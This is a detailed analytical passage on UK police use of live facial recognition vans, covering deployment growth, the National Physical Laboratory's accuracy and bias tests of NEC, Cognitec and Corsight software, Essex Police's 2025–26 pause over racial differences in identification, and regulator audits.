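London's trials ended amid doubts about their legality. In July 2018, the London Policing Ethics Panel had called on the Metropolitan Police to publish its view of the law before holding any more, according to MayorWatch's *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology*. In July 2019, five months after the last trial, Fussey and Murray concluded that a court might very well find the trials unlawful. The Met declined their offer of a right of reply. It began using the technology operationally in early 2020, but the pandemic emptied the streets within weeks, and the force did not use the vans again until 2022.

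South Wales Police stopped using facial recognition because the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had used it unlawfully, although the court accepted that police had a legal basis for using it, as the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) notes. ITV News reported in 2023 that the force was bringing its cameras back. By then the National Physical Laboratory had tested newer software for the two forces.

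### From trials to routine

Recorded van deployments quadrupled in 2024, to at least 256. The number of faces scanned more than doubled, to nearly 4.7 million, according to Liberty Investigates, which added up the forces' published data. A picture caption in the same article gives a figure of more than five million, but the text supports the lower one. The average deployment in 2024 scanned about 18,000 faces, roughly half as many as the year before, which would fit a move from big events to ordinary high streets.

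The number of people scanned must be lower than the 4.7 million faces scanned, if only because many people pass the cameras more than once. Hertfordshire Constabulary's *Deployment Summary Report* (2026) records that police cameras in Hatfield, a town north of London, processed 6,879 faces on 23 May 2026, but the system counted only 2,786 people. Forces may count differently, so this ratio cannot be used to work out how many people the 4.7 million faces represent.

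No national total for 2025 appears to be public, but individual forces' figures suggest further growth. The Metropolitan Police carried out 203 deployments across all 32 London boroughs between September 2024 and September 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). More than three million faces passed its cameras in 2025, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The two figures cover different periods, and the deployment figure overlaps with the national count for 2024, so it cannot simply be added to that count. Outside London, Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows eight deployments and about 150,000 faces between 19 November and 19 December 2025.

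The Metropolitan Police said in October 2025 that it would be "scaling up" its use of facial recognition (BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). In January 2026 it carried out 21 deployments, twice as many as in all the trial years combined. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, had told Liberty Investigates that the force took "really quite small steps" and reviewed each one, but the overall increase was large.

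The two forces also bid for £1.6 million from the Home Office to put permanent cameras in London's West End and at Cardiff's main railway station. Static cameras went up in Croydon instead, in October 2025. The Metropolitan Police had already fixed cameras to poles in Stratford during the 2018 trials, although the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* calls Croydon the first time the force had managed without a van.

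### What has changed since the trials

The ten Home Office vans of 2025 use NEC's NeoFace V4, which is newer than the software used in the trials. The Metropolitan Police set a threshold of 0.64 at its 2026 deployments, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 in South Wales during the evaluation. The higher threshold is not necessarily stricter, because a score of 0.6 from one algorithm may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

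In the two Romford trials of 2019, the system raised 26 alerts, and identity checks confirmed six. On four visits there between January and July 2026, the force recorded 30 alerts and classed them all as true, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The 2026 watchlists were seven to nine times as long as those in 2019, which would have meant several times as many false alerts with the same software and threshold. At the Notting Hill Carnival, only one of the 97 alerts in 2016 and 2017 was correct, compared with 96 of 98 in 2025, as Police Professional reported.

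The recent figures are the force's own, whereas an independent researcher observed the Romford trials. But different ways of counting cannot explain a gap this wide, so quoting the 19% as today's accuracy would be badly misleading. The software, cameras and settings all changed in between, and the records cannot show how much each contributed.

### What the newer forces took over

The newer forces adopted a working system from London and South Wales. South Wales Police fitted two movable cameras to each of its four vans in 2017, and the equipment in Hatfield also had two cameras, labelled front and rear. Hertfordshire still uses a "blue" watchlist of police staff to check that the system is working, as the London and South Wales forces did in their trials.

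Lending vans passes on experience as well as equipment, and operators had little experience at first. South Wales Police trained 38 operators for the Champions League final, in sessions run largely by an NEC engineer. The session the Cardiff researchers attended lasted about three hours. Later recruits got brief instructions from whoever had used the system before. Forces now promise more. Cumbria Police, for example, say in a data protection assessment that trained personnel will review a van's alerts.

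National guidance has also filled some of the gaps that Fussey and Murray criticised. The College of Policing's *Where* tells forces to consider how much privacy people expect in a place and how many cameras the operation needs. The 24-hour limit on loading watchlists addresses stale records, but only if the databases behind the list are up to date.

Watchlists have changed most in London. For the trials, staff built a separate list by hand for each operation, sometimes using cropped screenshots of custody photographs. The 2026 lists hold roughly 15,000 to 19,000 faces. On 6 January 2026, the list used in Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 faces, and the list used in Harrow, on the other side of the city, had 16,834. The force officially makes a new list each time, but it seems in effect to be using one London-wide list with small daily changes.

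Newer forces cannot learn from London's public records how many staff a van needs. The Metropolitan Police refused a freedom of information request for the number at each deployment, arguing that disclosure would harm its operations.

### Smaller towns

A van can spend hours in a quieter place without finding anyone. The table compares single deployments from the three forces' records.

| Place and date | Faces on watchlist | Faces scanned | Alerts |
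|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield, 23 May 2026 | 1,098 | 6,879 | 0, apart from police staff |
| Pendleton, Salford, 13 December 2025 | 2,734 | 1,824 | 0 |
| Bolton, 22 November 2025 | 2,923 | 3,204 | 0 |
| Manchester city centre, 12 December 2025 | 9,233 | 40,766 | 15 |
| Deptford, London, 27 July 2026 | 18,007 | 2,871 | 7 |
| Brixton, London, 27 February 2026 | 17,409 | 41,202 | 25 |

In Hatfield, the system made seven matches in four and a half hours, all of police staff on the blue list. The equipment was working, but nobody the police were looking for triggered an alert.

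Crowd size explains only part of the difference. The Deptford deployment scanned slightly fewer faces than the one in Bolton but produced seven alerts, all of which the Metropolitan Police classed as true. Its watchlist was six times as long as Bolton's, and more of the people on it may have lived nearby. Some London deployments also produce no alerts, including one in August 2026 in which a van in Shoreditch scanned 2,953 faces.

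The government therefore cannot multiply London's results to forecast what 40 more vans will achieve. If a force in a smaller town copied London's long watchlist, many of the extra faces would belong to people with no reason to be in the town, and each extra face would add to the risk of a false alert.

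## National Physical Laboratory tests of accuracy and bias

When the government says that an independent body has tested the vans' algorithm, it is relying on a study from the summer of 2022, three years before the first Home Office vans. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran the study for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police with Home Office funding. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) found that the software identified people on the watchlist 89% of the time. The estimate of one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, for a watchlist of 10,000 faces, also comes from this study.

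NPL does not appear to have reported separately on the ten vans of 2025, which use the same algorithm, so claims about their accuracy depend on how well the 2022 results apply to them. The 89% figure is for a lower threshold than London's vans now use.

### How the test worked

NPL recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76. Most came through agencies that supply film extras, and some were teenage police cadets. Of the volunteers, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black and 170 as White. Most of the others were of mixed or other ethnicity. They all joined the crowds at five real police deployments, four in London's West End and one in central Cardiff. Each walked past the cameras about ten times, giving the software roughly 4,000 chances to recognise a volunteer.

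The volunteers were not on the police watchlists, so the operations could continue undisturbed. NPL saved the video and later ran it through NEC's NeoFace V4 with the HD5 face detector, the version both forces were using. It measured identification with a list that combined the volunteers' photographs with about 178,000 of the Metropolitan Police's custody images. It measured false alerts with the custody images alone, so any match to a volunteer had to be wrong.

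The test watchlist was about 20 times as long as any the police had used. With a normal watchlist, 4,000 walks might well have produced no false alerts, leaving nothing to compare between groups. NPL then scaled the false-alert rates down in proportion to the length of a normal list. The custody images came in roughly equal numbers from men and women in each of the three ethnic groups.

### Accuracy at each threshold

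| Threshold | Walks on which the software identified a listed volunteer | False-positive rate, list of 178,000 | Estimated false-positive rate, list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | Under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60, adjusted face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

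For the adjusted run at 0.60, NPL set the software to accept faces that were less clear or turned further from the camera. The software found more of the volunteers, but some of the extra face images were poor and more likely to match the wrong person.

These results are much better than those for earlier versions of NeoFace. With lists of 2,000 to 4,000 faces, those versions identified about 72% of listed people and raised a false alert for one passer-by in 1,000.

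The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* quotes the 89% identification rate and the false alert rate of one in 6,000 "at worst". Both figures come from the adjusted run at a threshold of 0.60, but the Metropolitan Police used 0.64 at its 2026 deployments. At 0.64 the software identified volunteers on 79% of walks, so a van would miss about two wanted people in ten instead of one. Adjusting the face detection might reduce the misses, but NPL published no result for that adjustment at 0.64. It recorded no false alerts at 0.64, even against 178,000 faces. The official figures therefore probably overstate both the share of wanted people a van finds at this threshold and the number of strangers it wrongly flags.

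The rate of one in 6,000 for a van set at 0.60 is an average across all the volunteers, so "at worst" is also wrong for that setting. For a London-style list of 10,000, Mansfield estimated rates of one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and one in 4,700 for Black women. The rates for White people and Asian women were below one in 10,000.

### What "no statistically significant difference" means

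The next table gives the results by group for the adjusted run at 0.60, the only one for which NPL published identification rates by group.

| Group | Volunteers | Identified | People wrongly matched at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 205 | 87% | 2 |
| Male | 198 | 90% | 5 |
| Asian | 98 | 91% | 4 |
| Black | 111 | 86% | 3 |
| White | 170 | 89% | 0 |
| Under 21 | About 100 | 84% | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | About 100 | 87% | 7 |
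| 31 to 42 | About 100 | 91% | 0 |
| Over 42 | About 100 | 93% | 0 |

NPL used the conventional 5% level of significance. A difference between groups is significant at that level if a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in 20 when the system is equally accurate for each group. A gap that is not significant may still be real, because the test may have been too small to detect it.

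The difference for Black women came closest to statistical significance. The software identified them on 83% of walks, compared with 90% for everyone else, and a gap that large had a 5.1% probability of arising by chance. Only 60 Black women and girls took part. The averages and spreads that Mansfield gives imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about zero to 14 percentage points. If the true gap were ten points, a test this size would detect it only about four times in five. "No statistically significant difference" accurately describes the result for sex and ethnicity, but the data are also compatible with a large gap.

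Under one of NPL's criteria, a system is "equitable" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so it is more likely to pass in a smaller study. But NPL made many comparisons without tightening the 5% significance level to allow for their number, which made it more likely to report a difference that was due only to chance.

The twelve false alerts at 0.60 are harder still to interpret. They involved seven volunteers, and NPL judged the imbalance between groups not significant. None of the seven was White, although White people made up 45% of the volunteers in the three ethnic groups. If every volunteer had been equally likely to be wrongly matched, the chance that none of the seven would be White was about 1.5%. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was identified after the results were known. Still, the seven cases are poor evidence that the software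 treats the groups equally.

If the software makes no errors in 4,000 independent walks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.075%. That rate scales to one false alert for every 14,000 passers-by on a list of 17,000 faces, which is typical of London in 2026. Black women made only about 600 of the walks, so the rate for them could be as high as one in 2,100 on the same list, which would still meet the College of Policing's rule of thumb of one in 1,000. The real uncertainty is somewhat wider, because the software tends to make repeated mistakes about the same few people.

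### Age, height and crowds

At a setting of 0.60, the software identified volunteers under 21 significantly less often than older ones, and volunteers over 42 significantly more often than younger ones. Yet the Home Office said in August 2025 that NPL had found "no bias for ethnicity, age or gender" at the settings police use, and the factsheet later made a similar claim about statistical significance. NPL published no identification rates by group at 0.64, so its results support the claim at that setting only for false alerts.

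Youth may not fully explain why the software identified the youngest volunteers less often. Most of them were cadets who came on 16 July 2022, when Oxford Street was at its most crowded and shorter people were more easily hidden behind others. That day, the software identified people under 170 centimetres tall on 77% of walks and taller people on 91%. Across all five deployments, identification fell from 91% to 85% when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera. Police can reduce this problem by choosing a less crowded spot.

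### Lower thresholds and longer watchlists

Differences by ethnicity became clear at lower thresholds. At 0.58, the software wrongly matched 15 volunteers, of whom 11 were Black, four were Asian and none were White. At 0.56, it wrongly matched 33, of whom 22 were Black, eight were Asian and three were White. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks but were two-thirds of those wrongly matched at 0.56, an imbalance NPL found statistically significant.

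The software tends to give higher scores when comparing two different Black people than when comparing two different White people, whatever the threshold. But if the threshold is above nearly all of those scores, few people in any group trigger a false alert, which is why Mansfield recommended 0.60 or above. He told MPs in 2023 that the system showed a bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds", but that he did not believe the police used them, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

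The false alert rate also depends on the size and make-up of the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.56, with a 10,000-face list that matched the ethnic mix of arrests in London, Mansfield estimated a false alert for one Black woman in 920 and one White man in 5,800. With a 1,000-face list based on arrests in south Wales, White men had the highest estimated rate, at one in 32,000. People are most often mistaken for others of the same sex and ethnicity, so a list of mostly White men produces more false alerts for White men.

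The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how much a finding that software is equitable can depend on the size of the watchlist. Apollo 4, Corsight's rival to NeoFace, scores matches on its own scale. At a threshold of 50, NPL judged it equitable with 1,800 faces on the list but not with 18,000. With the longer list, NPL expected a false alert for about one Black woman in 375, well above the College's limit. At 55, it judged the software equitable with either list, but only three volunteers had been wrongly matched.

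At 0.60, London's current lists would nearly double Mansfield's estimated false-alert rates for every group, though at 0.64 their length probably matters little.

### Which forces the results apply to

The 2023 results apply directly only to forces that use the same software at a similar threshold.

| Force | Software | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | NeoFace V4 | 0.64 in 2026 |
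| South Wales | NeoFace V4 | Unclear |
| Surrey and Sussex | NeoFace, the version NPL tested | 0.64 by default |
| Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, Bedfordshire, Thames Valley, Hampshire | The same algorithm in the Home Office's vans | Unclear |
| Norfolk | NeoFace since January 2026, Corsight before | Unclear |
| Essex | Corsight | On a different scale |

Surrey Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, written jointly with Sussex, explains that a national working group chose NeoFace for the vans but left the threshold to each force. A senior officer for the two forces set 0.64 as the default. Van operators cannot change it, but the forces can lower it if they receive specific intelligence and record their reasons. In the most serious cases, a van might therefore use a lower threshold to reduce the chance of missing someone, which would also make it more likely to flag innocent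 people.

The two forces' assessment also misreports the study. It attributes the identification results for sex and ethnicity to a threshold of 0.64, although NPL published them only for 0.60. It states that NPL found no demographic variation in live facial recognition, but Mansfield reported significant differences by age. It also states that 0.64 was the best setting in the test, whereas Mansfield recommended 0.60 or above. A threshold of 0.64 is more cautious than NPL's minimum, but the assessment does not mention that this setting cuts identification to 79%.

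Essex Police mistakenly relied on NPL's NeoFace results when it promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above". Big Brother Watch pointed out that the force was using Corsight's software instead (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). NeoFace identified Black women least often, whereas Corsight's software identified White men least often (86%) and Black men most often (94%). Neither set of differences was significant.

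Norfolk changed its software (Mason, *Equality impact assessment*, 2025), so the 2023 study now applies to the force. Forces that borrow a van presumably use the lender's software, but they still need to find out which threshold it is set to.

### From the test to ordinary policing

In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge welcomed the study, saying that it showed a substantial improvement in accuracy and answered calls for independent testing. As the title indicates, the centre still saw a need for greater public understanding and oversight. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, argued in response to the Home Office consultation that bans would prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to regulate the technology well. He wants regulation to rest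 on real-world evidence rather than untested academic theories.

The NPL study was more realistic than most laboratory work. It used real streets, ordinary police cameras and dense crowds, and many volunteers wore sunhats or sunglasses. But all five days were bright and sunny, so the study did not measure accuracy in rain or on dark winter evenings. NPL also told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, although real passers-by often do.

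The photographs also gave the software an advantage, because NPL took good custody-style pictures of the volunteers within a day or two of filming them. A wanted person's custody image may be years old, and Mansfield noted that the study could not measure the effect of ageing. However, NPL worked from compressed video, which may have made the software perform slightly worse than it would have live.

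An equipment failure in Cardiff showed how much accuracy depends on the people who set up the cameras. The cameras broke down on a day when the temperature reached 33°C, and police put up a replacement without the usual adjustments. The software identified significantly fewer volunteers until NPL changed the settings and ran the recording again. During a live deployment, a van crew could not go back and rescan people who had already walked past.

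Supporters can cite tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms in those tests miss less than 1% of matches when false positives are held at 0.3%, and people make far more mistakes at similar tasks. This is good evidence that the technology has improved, but tests of the leading algorithms do not measure how one older version performs on a British street. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would also be three times the College's limit for a van.

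Testing more volunteers would help most in determining whether the software is biased. NPL kept the videos and photographs for later tests, which makes it easy to compare new software with old on the same material. But every such test uses the same 400 or so people, filmed on the same sunny days, and repeating it does not enlarge the groups being compared.

### The algorithm for searching stored images

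The largest differences by ethnicity that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has published are for software that no van uses. Police use this software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, to search the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office released in December 2025, reports a test of the software on photographs of 401 of the same volunteers against about 180,000 custody images.

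When NPL set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches. Problems arose in searches for people who were not in the database, where any match is false. The table gives the share of these searches that returned at least one false match.

| Volunteers | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
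| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black female | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black male | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for White volunteers. That ratio is very uncertain because the White figure appears to come from a single person, but the gap was far too large to be due to chance. The software also made more false matches for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%), and for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

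The people at risk are those in the database, who could become suspects because they resemble someone in a CCTV picture. The choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when NPL searched for equal numbers from each group, but 9% when it weighted the searches to reflect arrests.

The real database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. That is about 90 times as many as the test used, so a search at the same threshold would return many more false matches.

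Raising the threshold reduces these errors but makes the software miss more correct matches. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found only 87% of Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian volunteers. Police briefly tried a higher threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Liberty Investigates, cites official documents stating that this greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained that searches now "returned results of limited benefit". CCTV pictures are usually worse than NPL's photographs, so a strict threshold probably rejects more correct matches in practice than it did in the test.

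The Home Office answers that a trained operator and then an investigator check every possible match. It has reissued the training and asked the police inspectorate to examine whether these safeguards work. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was less satisfied. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

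The software's age made the problem worse. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Leaving version 5.5 in place for five years was risky, though updating it without a new test would have been risky too.

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that a replacement, "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", would be available for forces to roll out from 2027. It did not name the product, but it is probably the algorithm from the company Idemia that the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested for the Home Office's new national matching service. Eleven months earlier, the factsheet had claimed only that a new algorithm could be used "at settings with no statistically significant bias". The earlier wording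 is safer because it limits the claim to particular settings and to what a test can detect.

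## The Essex field test and the pause that followed

Essex Police stopped using its live facial recognition vans after 26 August 2025, because University of Cambridge researchers had found that the cameras identified Black people on a watchlist more often than others on it. The vans returned in April 2026. Essex uses software from the Israeli company Corsight, so the findings do not apply directly to the Home Office's vans, which use NEC's software. But two independent tests of Corsight's software, one on the street and one on recorded video, gave very different results at the same threshold.

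### The test in Chelmsford

Essex Police commissioned the Cambridge study, which came out on 12 March 2026. The researchers had 188 actors walk past marked police vans in Chelmsford during live deployments, according to Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. They recorded 2,251 observations, about 12 per actor. Because they knew who was on the watchlist, they could count the people the system missed.

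Biometric Update reported that the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, the one Essex used on the street. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups. According to the report, the ethnic difference was statistically significant and "raises questions about fairness that require continued monitoring". Press accounts do not give the length of the watchlist, which would affect the rate of false alerts.

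The overall rate deserves at least as much attention as the differences between groups. If it holds for real suspects, an Essex van misses about half of the wanted people who walk past it.

### What "27 per cent more likely" measures

Stevens (2026) reports in *Police force stops using facial recognition tech* that the system was 27% more likely to identify Black people than everyone else, 31% more likely to identify them than White people, and 14% more likely to identify men than women. Stevens does not explain what these percentages compare, so the table applies each of three possible meanings to 1,000 Black people and 1,000 other people on a watchlist. The counts are inferred from the overall rate of 50.7% and from Black people's share of the observations, 536 out of 2,251 (23.8%), according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

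| If 27% is | Black people identified | Others identified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ratio of the two rates | 605 | 476 | 129 |
| A ratio of the odds | 552 | 493 | 59 |
| A gap in percentage points | 713 | 443 | 270 |

The first row is the best guess, because "27 per cent more likely" in ordinary English means a ratio of rates, and 476 multiplied by 1.27 is 605. The second row is also quite possible, because researchers often report odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes and journalists often turn these into "more likely". The odds here are the number of people identified divided by the number missed. The third row is the least plausible, because it would mean that the system identified about seven in ten Black people and only four in ten White people, and a report with that result would probably have contained stronger words than "questions about fairness".

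### The second test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Corsight's Apollo 4 software on the video it had recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022 for its study of NEC's software. It found no statistically significant difference in identification by sex, ethnicity or age at a threshold of 55. Essex Police cites the same finding for thresholds of 60 and 65.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
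| Setting | Live deployments in Chelmsford | Recordings from London and Cardiff |
| People | 188 | 401 |
| Walks past the camera | 2,251 | About 4,000 |
| Identified at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people identified | About 60% (inferred) | 90.8% |
| White people identified | About 46% (inferred) | 87.6% |
| Ethnic difference significant? | Yes | No |

The inferred figures treat Stevens's percentages as ratios of rates.

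Nobody appears to have explained publicly why the same software found nine in ten people in one test and five in ten in the other. Different conditions probably account for much of the gap. NPL's test used fresh photographs and video from bright summer days. The fieldwork in Chelmsford began in December 2024, according to Essex Police's equality impact assessment, so some of it probably took place in poor winter light. Even across NPL's five sunny days, the identification rate varied from 84% to 93%, slightly more than it varied across groups defined by both sex and ethnicity (86% to 94%).

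In November 2025 the Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent panel that advises public services in Essex, suggested that the force bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. No joint explanation seems to have followed. Until one does, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to how many people an Essex van finds, because it comes from a test of the force's own equipment on a street in Essex.

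### One gap, two verdicts

The two tests differ on whether the variation was significant, but both found that the software identified Black people most often. NPL's own results show how this can happen. At a threshold of 55, the identification rates of Black and White volunteers differed by 3.2 percentage points, and the probability of differences that large between ethnic groups arising by chance (the p-value) was 0.23. At a threshold of 40, the software identified 97.4% of Black volunteers and 94.2% of White volunteers. The gap was again 3.2 points, but the p-value was 0.043, and NPL classed the variation as significant.

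The gap between groups was the same size at 40 as at 55, but it was easier to detect at 40 because the software identified nearly everybody on nearly every walk, so individual results varied less. At 55, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about minus one to plus seven points, which is consistent with no difference or with one twice as large as NPL measured.

Percentage points also make the two tests look further apart than they are. When a system finds nine people in ten, its detection rates can't differ much between groups, so it helps to compare how many people it misses. In NPL's test, the software missed 92 of every 1,000 walks by Black volunteers and 124 of every 1,000 by White volunteers, or 1.35 times as many. In Chelmsford, if the 31% is a ratio of rates, the equivalent figures are about 395 and 538, or 1.36 times as many. If the 31% is an odds ratio, the Chelmsford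 ratio is only about 1.15. Both Chelmsford ratios are well within NPL's margin of error of roughly 0.9 to 2.0.

Some of the gap NPL found between groups may be due to the day volunteers attended rather than to their faces. More of the Black volunteers came on 28 July 2022, the day with the best identification rate, and NPL notes that this contributed to the gap.

The Cambridge result may also be less certain than its 2,251 observations make it appear. Twelve walks by one actor are not independent tests, because the software is more likely to miss a face it has already missed once. NPL dealt with this by using a single average for each volunteer's walks. If the Cambridge actors all walked equally often, the comparison includes only about 45 Black people, and the press has not reported how the researchers allowed for the repeated walks.

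NPL tested all six groups together and found no statistically significant difference at the 5% level (p = 0.15). The gap between Black men (94.3%) and White men (86.5%) would easily be significant if tested on its own, but comparing the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results will often produce a gap that looks significant.

On balance, the two tests make a real difference more likely than not. Neither measures its size well.

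### Is it unfair to find one group more often?

Matt Bland, a criminologist who co-wrote the Cambridge report, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who walks past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. He thought this warranted further investigation. A critic of the pause could argue that a correct match harms nobody innocent, so the police had suspended a system because it worked well. The European Conservative's *Police Pause Facial Recognition After Higher Accuracy on Black Faces* framed the story much this way, putting "fairness" in quotation marks.

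Bland's point is arithmetically correct. Suppose a watchlist has 1,000 people on it, 200 of them Black, and they all walk past a van. At the rates in the first row of the table above, the system finds 121 of the Black people and 381 of the others. Black people make up 20% of the list but 24% of those found. A Black person on the list is therefore more likely to be arrested than someone else wanted for the same offence.

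The objection that nobody innocent is harmed assumes that everyone on a watchlist is guilty. A correct match means only that the system found the right face. Watchlists include suspects who have not been convicted, people complying with their bail conditions, and sometimes people whose cases are closed. If the system finds Black people more often, it also finds more of the Black people in these groups, and officers then stop them.

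But watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm. They benefit from being found, so missing White people lose out. Victims also lose out when their attacker belongs to a group that the software tends to miss.

Unequal identification is a strong reason to improve the software, but a weaker reason to switch it off. A person wanted on a valid warrant has no claim to go free because somebody else did. Making the software worse at recognising Black people would equalise the rates without helping anyone, whereas making it better at recognising everyone else would remove the unfairness and catch more suspects.

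### Why the threshold cannot fix it

Experts told Wilding and Booth that a change of settings could correct the imbalance, but NPL's results suggest that this would have significant drawbacks. The false-alert rates in the table are for a watchlist of 180,000 faces and would be about a hundredth as high for a list of 1,800.

| Threshold | Black men identified | White men identified | Black women wrongly flagged | White people wrongly flagged |
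|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 87% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 cuts the gap between Black and White men from nine points to five. It also makes the software 15 times as likely to flag a Black woman who is not on the list. The smaller gap would not justify the extra false matches, because an innocent person stopped in the street has a much stronger complaint than a wanted person who is caught.

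Wilding and Booth mention another possible cause, that the supplier overtrained the algorithm on Black faces. The results only loosely fit the idea that the software simply gives higher scores to Black faces, which would lead it to find more wanted Black people and wrongly flag more innocent ones. The software identified Black men most often, but it wrongly flagged Black women most often, and it identified Black women slightly less often than it identified the average volunteer.

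### The six false alerts

The Cambridge test also produced six false alerts, four of them for Black participants. The report described this imbalance as unlikely to be due to chance alone, but "suggestive rather than conclusive". If every observation were equally likely to produce a false alert, the chance of four or more of the six involving Black people would be about 3%.

That calculation assumes that the six alerts were independent, and they may not have been. NPL's test at a threshold of 55 produced seven false alerts, and the published averages imply that five of them were for the same Black woman, whom the software wrongly matched on half of her walks. One chance resemblance can cause repeated false alerts that look like a wider pattern. Wilding and Booth write of six people misidentified in Chelmsford, but the passage quoted from the report counts identifications, so there may have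 been fewer than six people.

The study recorded six false alerts in 2,251 observations, a rate of 0.27%. This is nearly three times the 0.1% limit suggested by the College of Policing, although the study describes false alerts as extremely rare and press reports repeat that description. The researchers tried several thresholds, and some of the six may have come from lower ones than Essex uses. That would help to explain why the force had recorded only four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces in its own deployments. Six false alerts are too few to establish whether the system stays within the limit.

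### The pause

Essex Police received the Cambridge findings first and NPL's about three months later. In between, according to *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting*, which the force published in May 2026, it stopped deployments, asked its supplier to improve the software, and consulted the ethics committee, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser and the national police lead for facial recognition.

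The public learned of the pause almost seven months after it began, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published an audit of the force. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch accused Essex of having "deployed a system they had not even tested" (Big Brother Watch (2026)). This is slightly overstated, because the force's equality assessment records testing before the first deployment in August 2024, along with American test results supplied by Corsight. But the Cambridge fieldwork, the first independent test of the system that Essex had commissioned, began about four months after that deployment.

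The force had warnings before the Cambridge results. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that the force had mistakenly relied on tests of NEC's software, and the force did not explain the mistake. By then the Cambridge work was under way and NPL had agreed to run its own test. The force deserves some credit for commissioning research that could embarrass it and for acting on the result, though it would have deserved more if it had done so before scanning people.

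### The regulator's findings

The ICO audited Essex Police in November 2025, with the force's consent (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026). The vans had already been off the road for more than two months, so the audit did not cause the pause, although a few later reports suggest it did. The auditors told the force to "reduce the risks" of bias and inaccuracy before using the vans again, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

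Even so, the ICO found a "reasonable" level of assurance for the force's live facial recognition and a "high" level for its retrospective searches. These grades cover data protection policies, records, training and lines of responsibility, so a force can score well even if its software misses half the people it is looking for.

On 17 March 2026, the same day as the audit, the ICO warned other forces about bias. All forces using facial recognition should routinely test for it, whether it comes from the design of the technology, its training data or the make-up of a watchlist (ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026)). This goes further than checking an algorithm once before buying it. For example, a force that borrows a van with a well-tested algorithm can still load a watchlist that changes who gets wrongly flagged.

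In August 2026 the ICO published the lessons from its audits of five forces, including Essex. It had made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. Emily Keaney, the deputy commissioner, said the audits had revealed inconsistent compliance with data protection law (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

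### What changed before the vans returned

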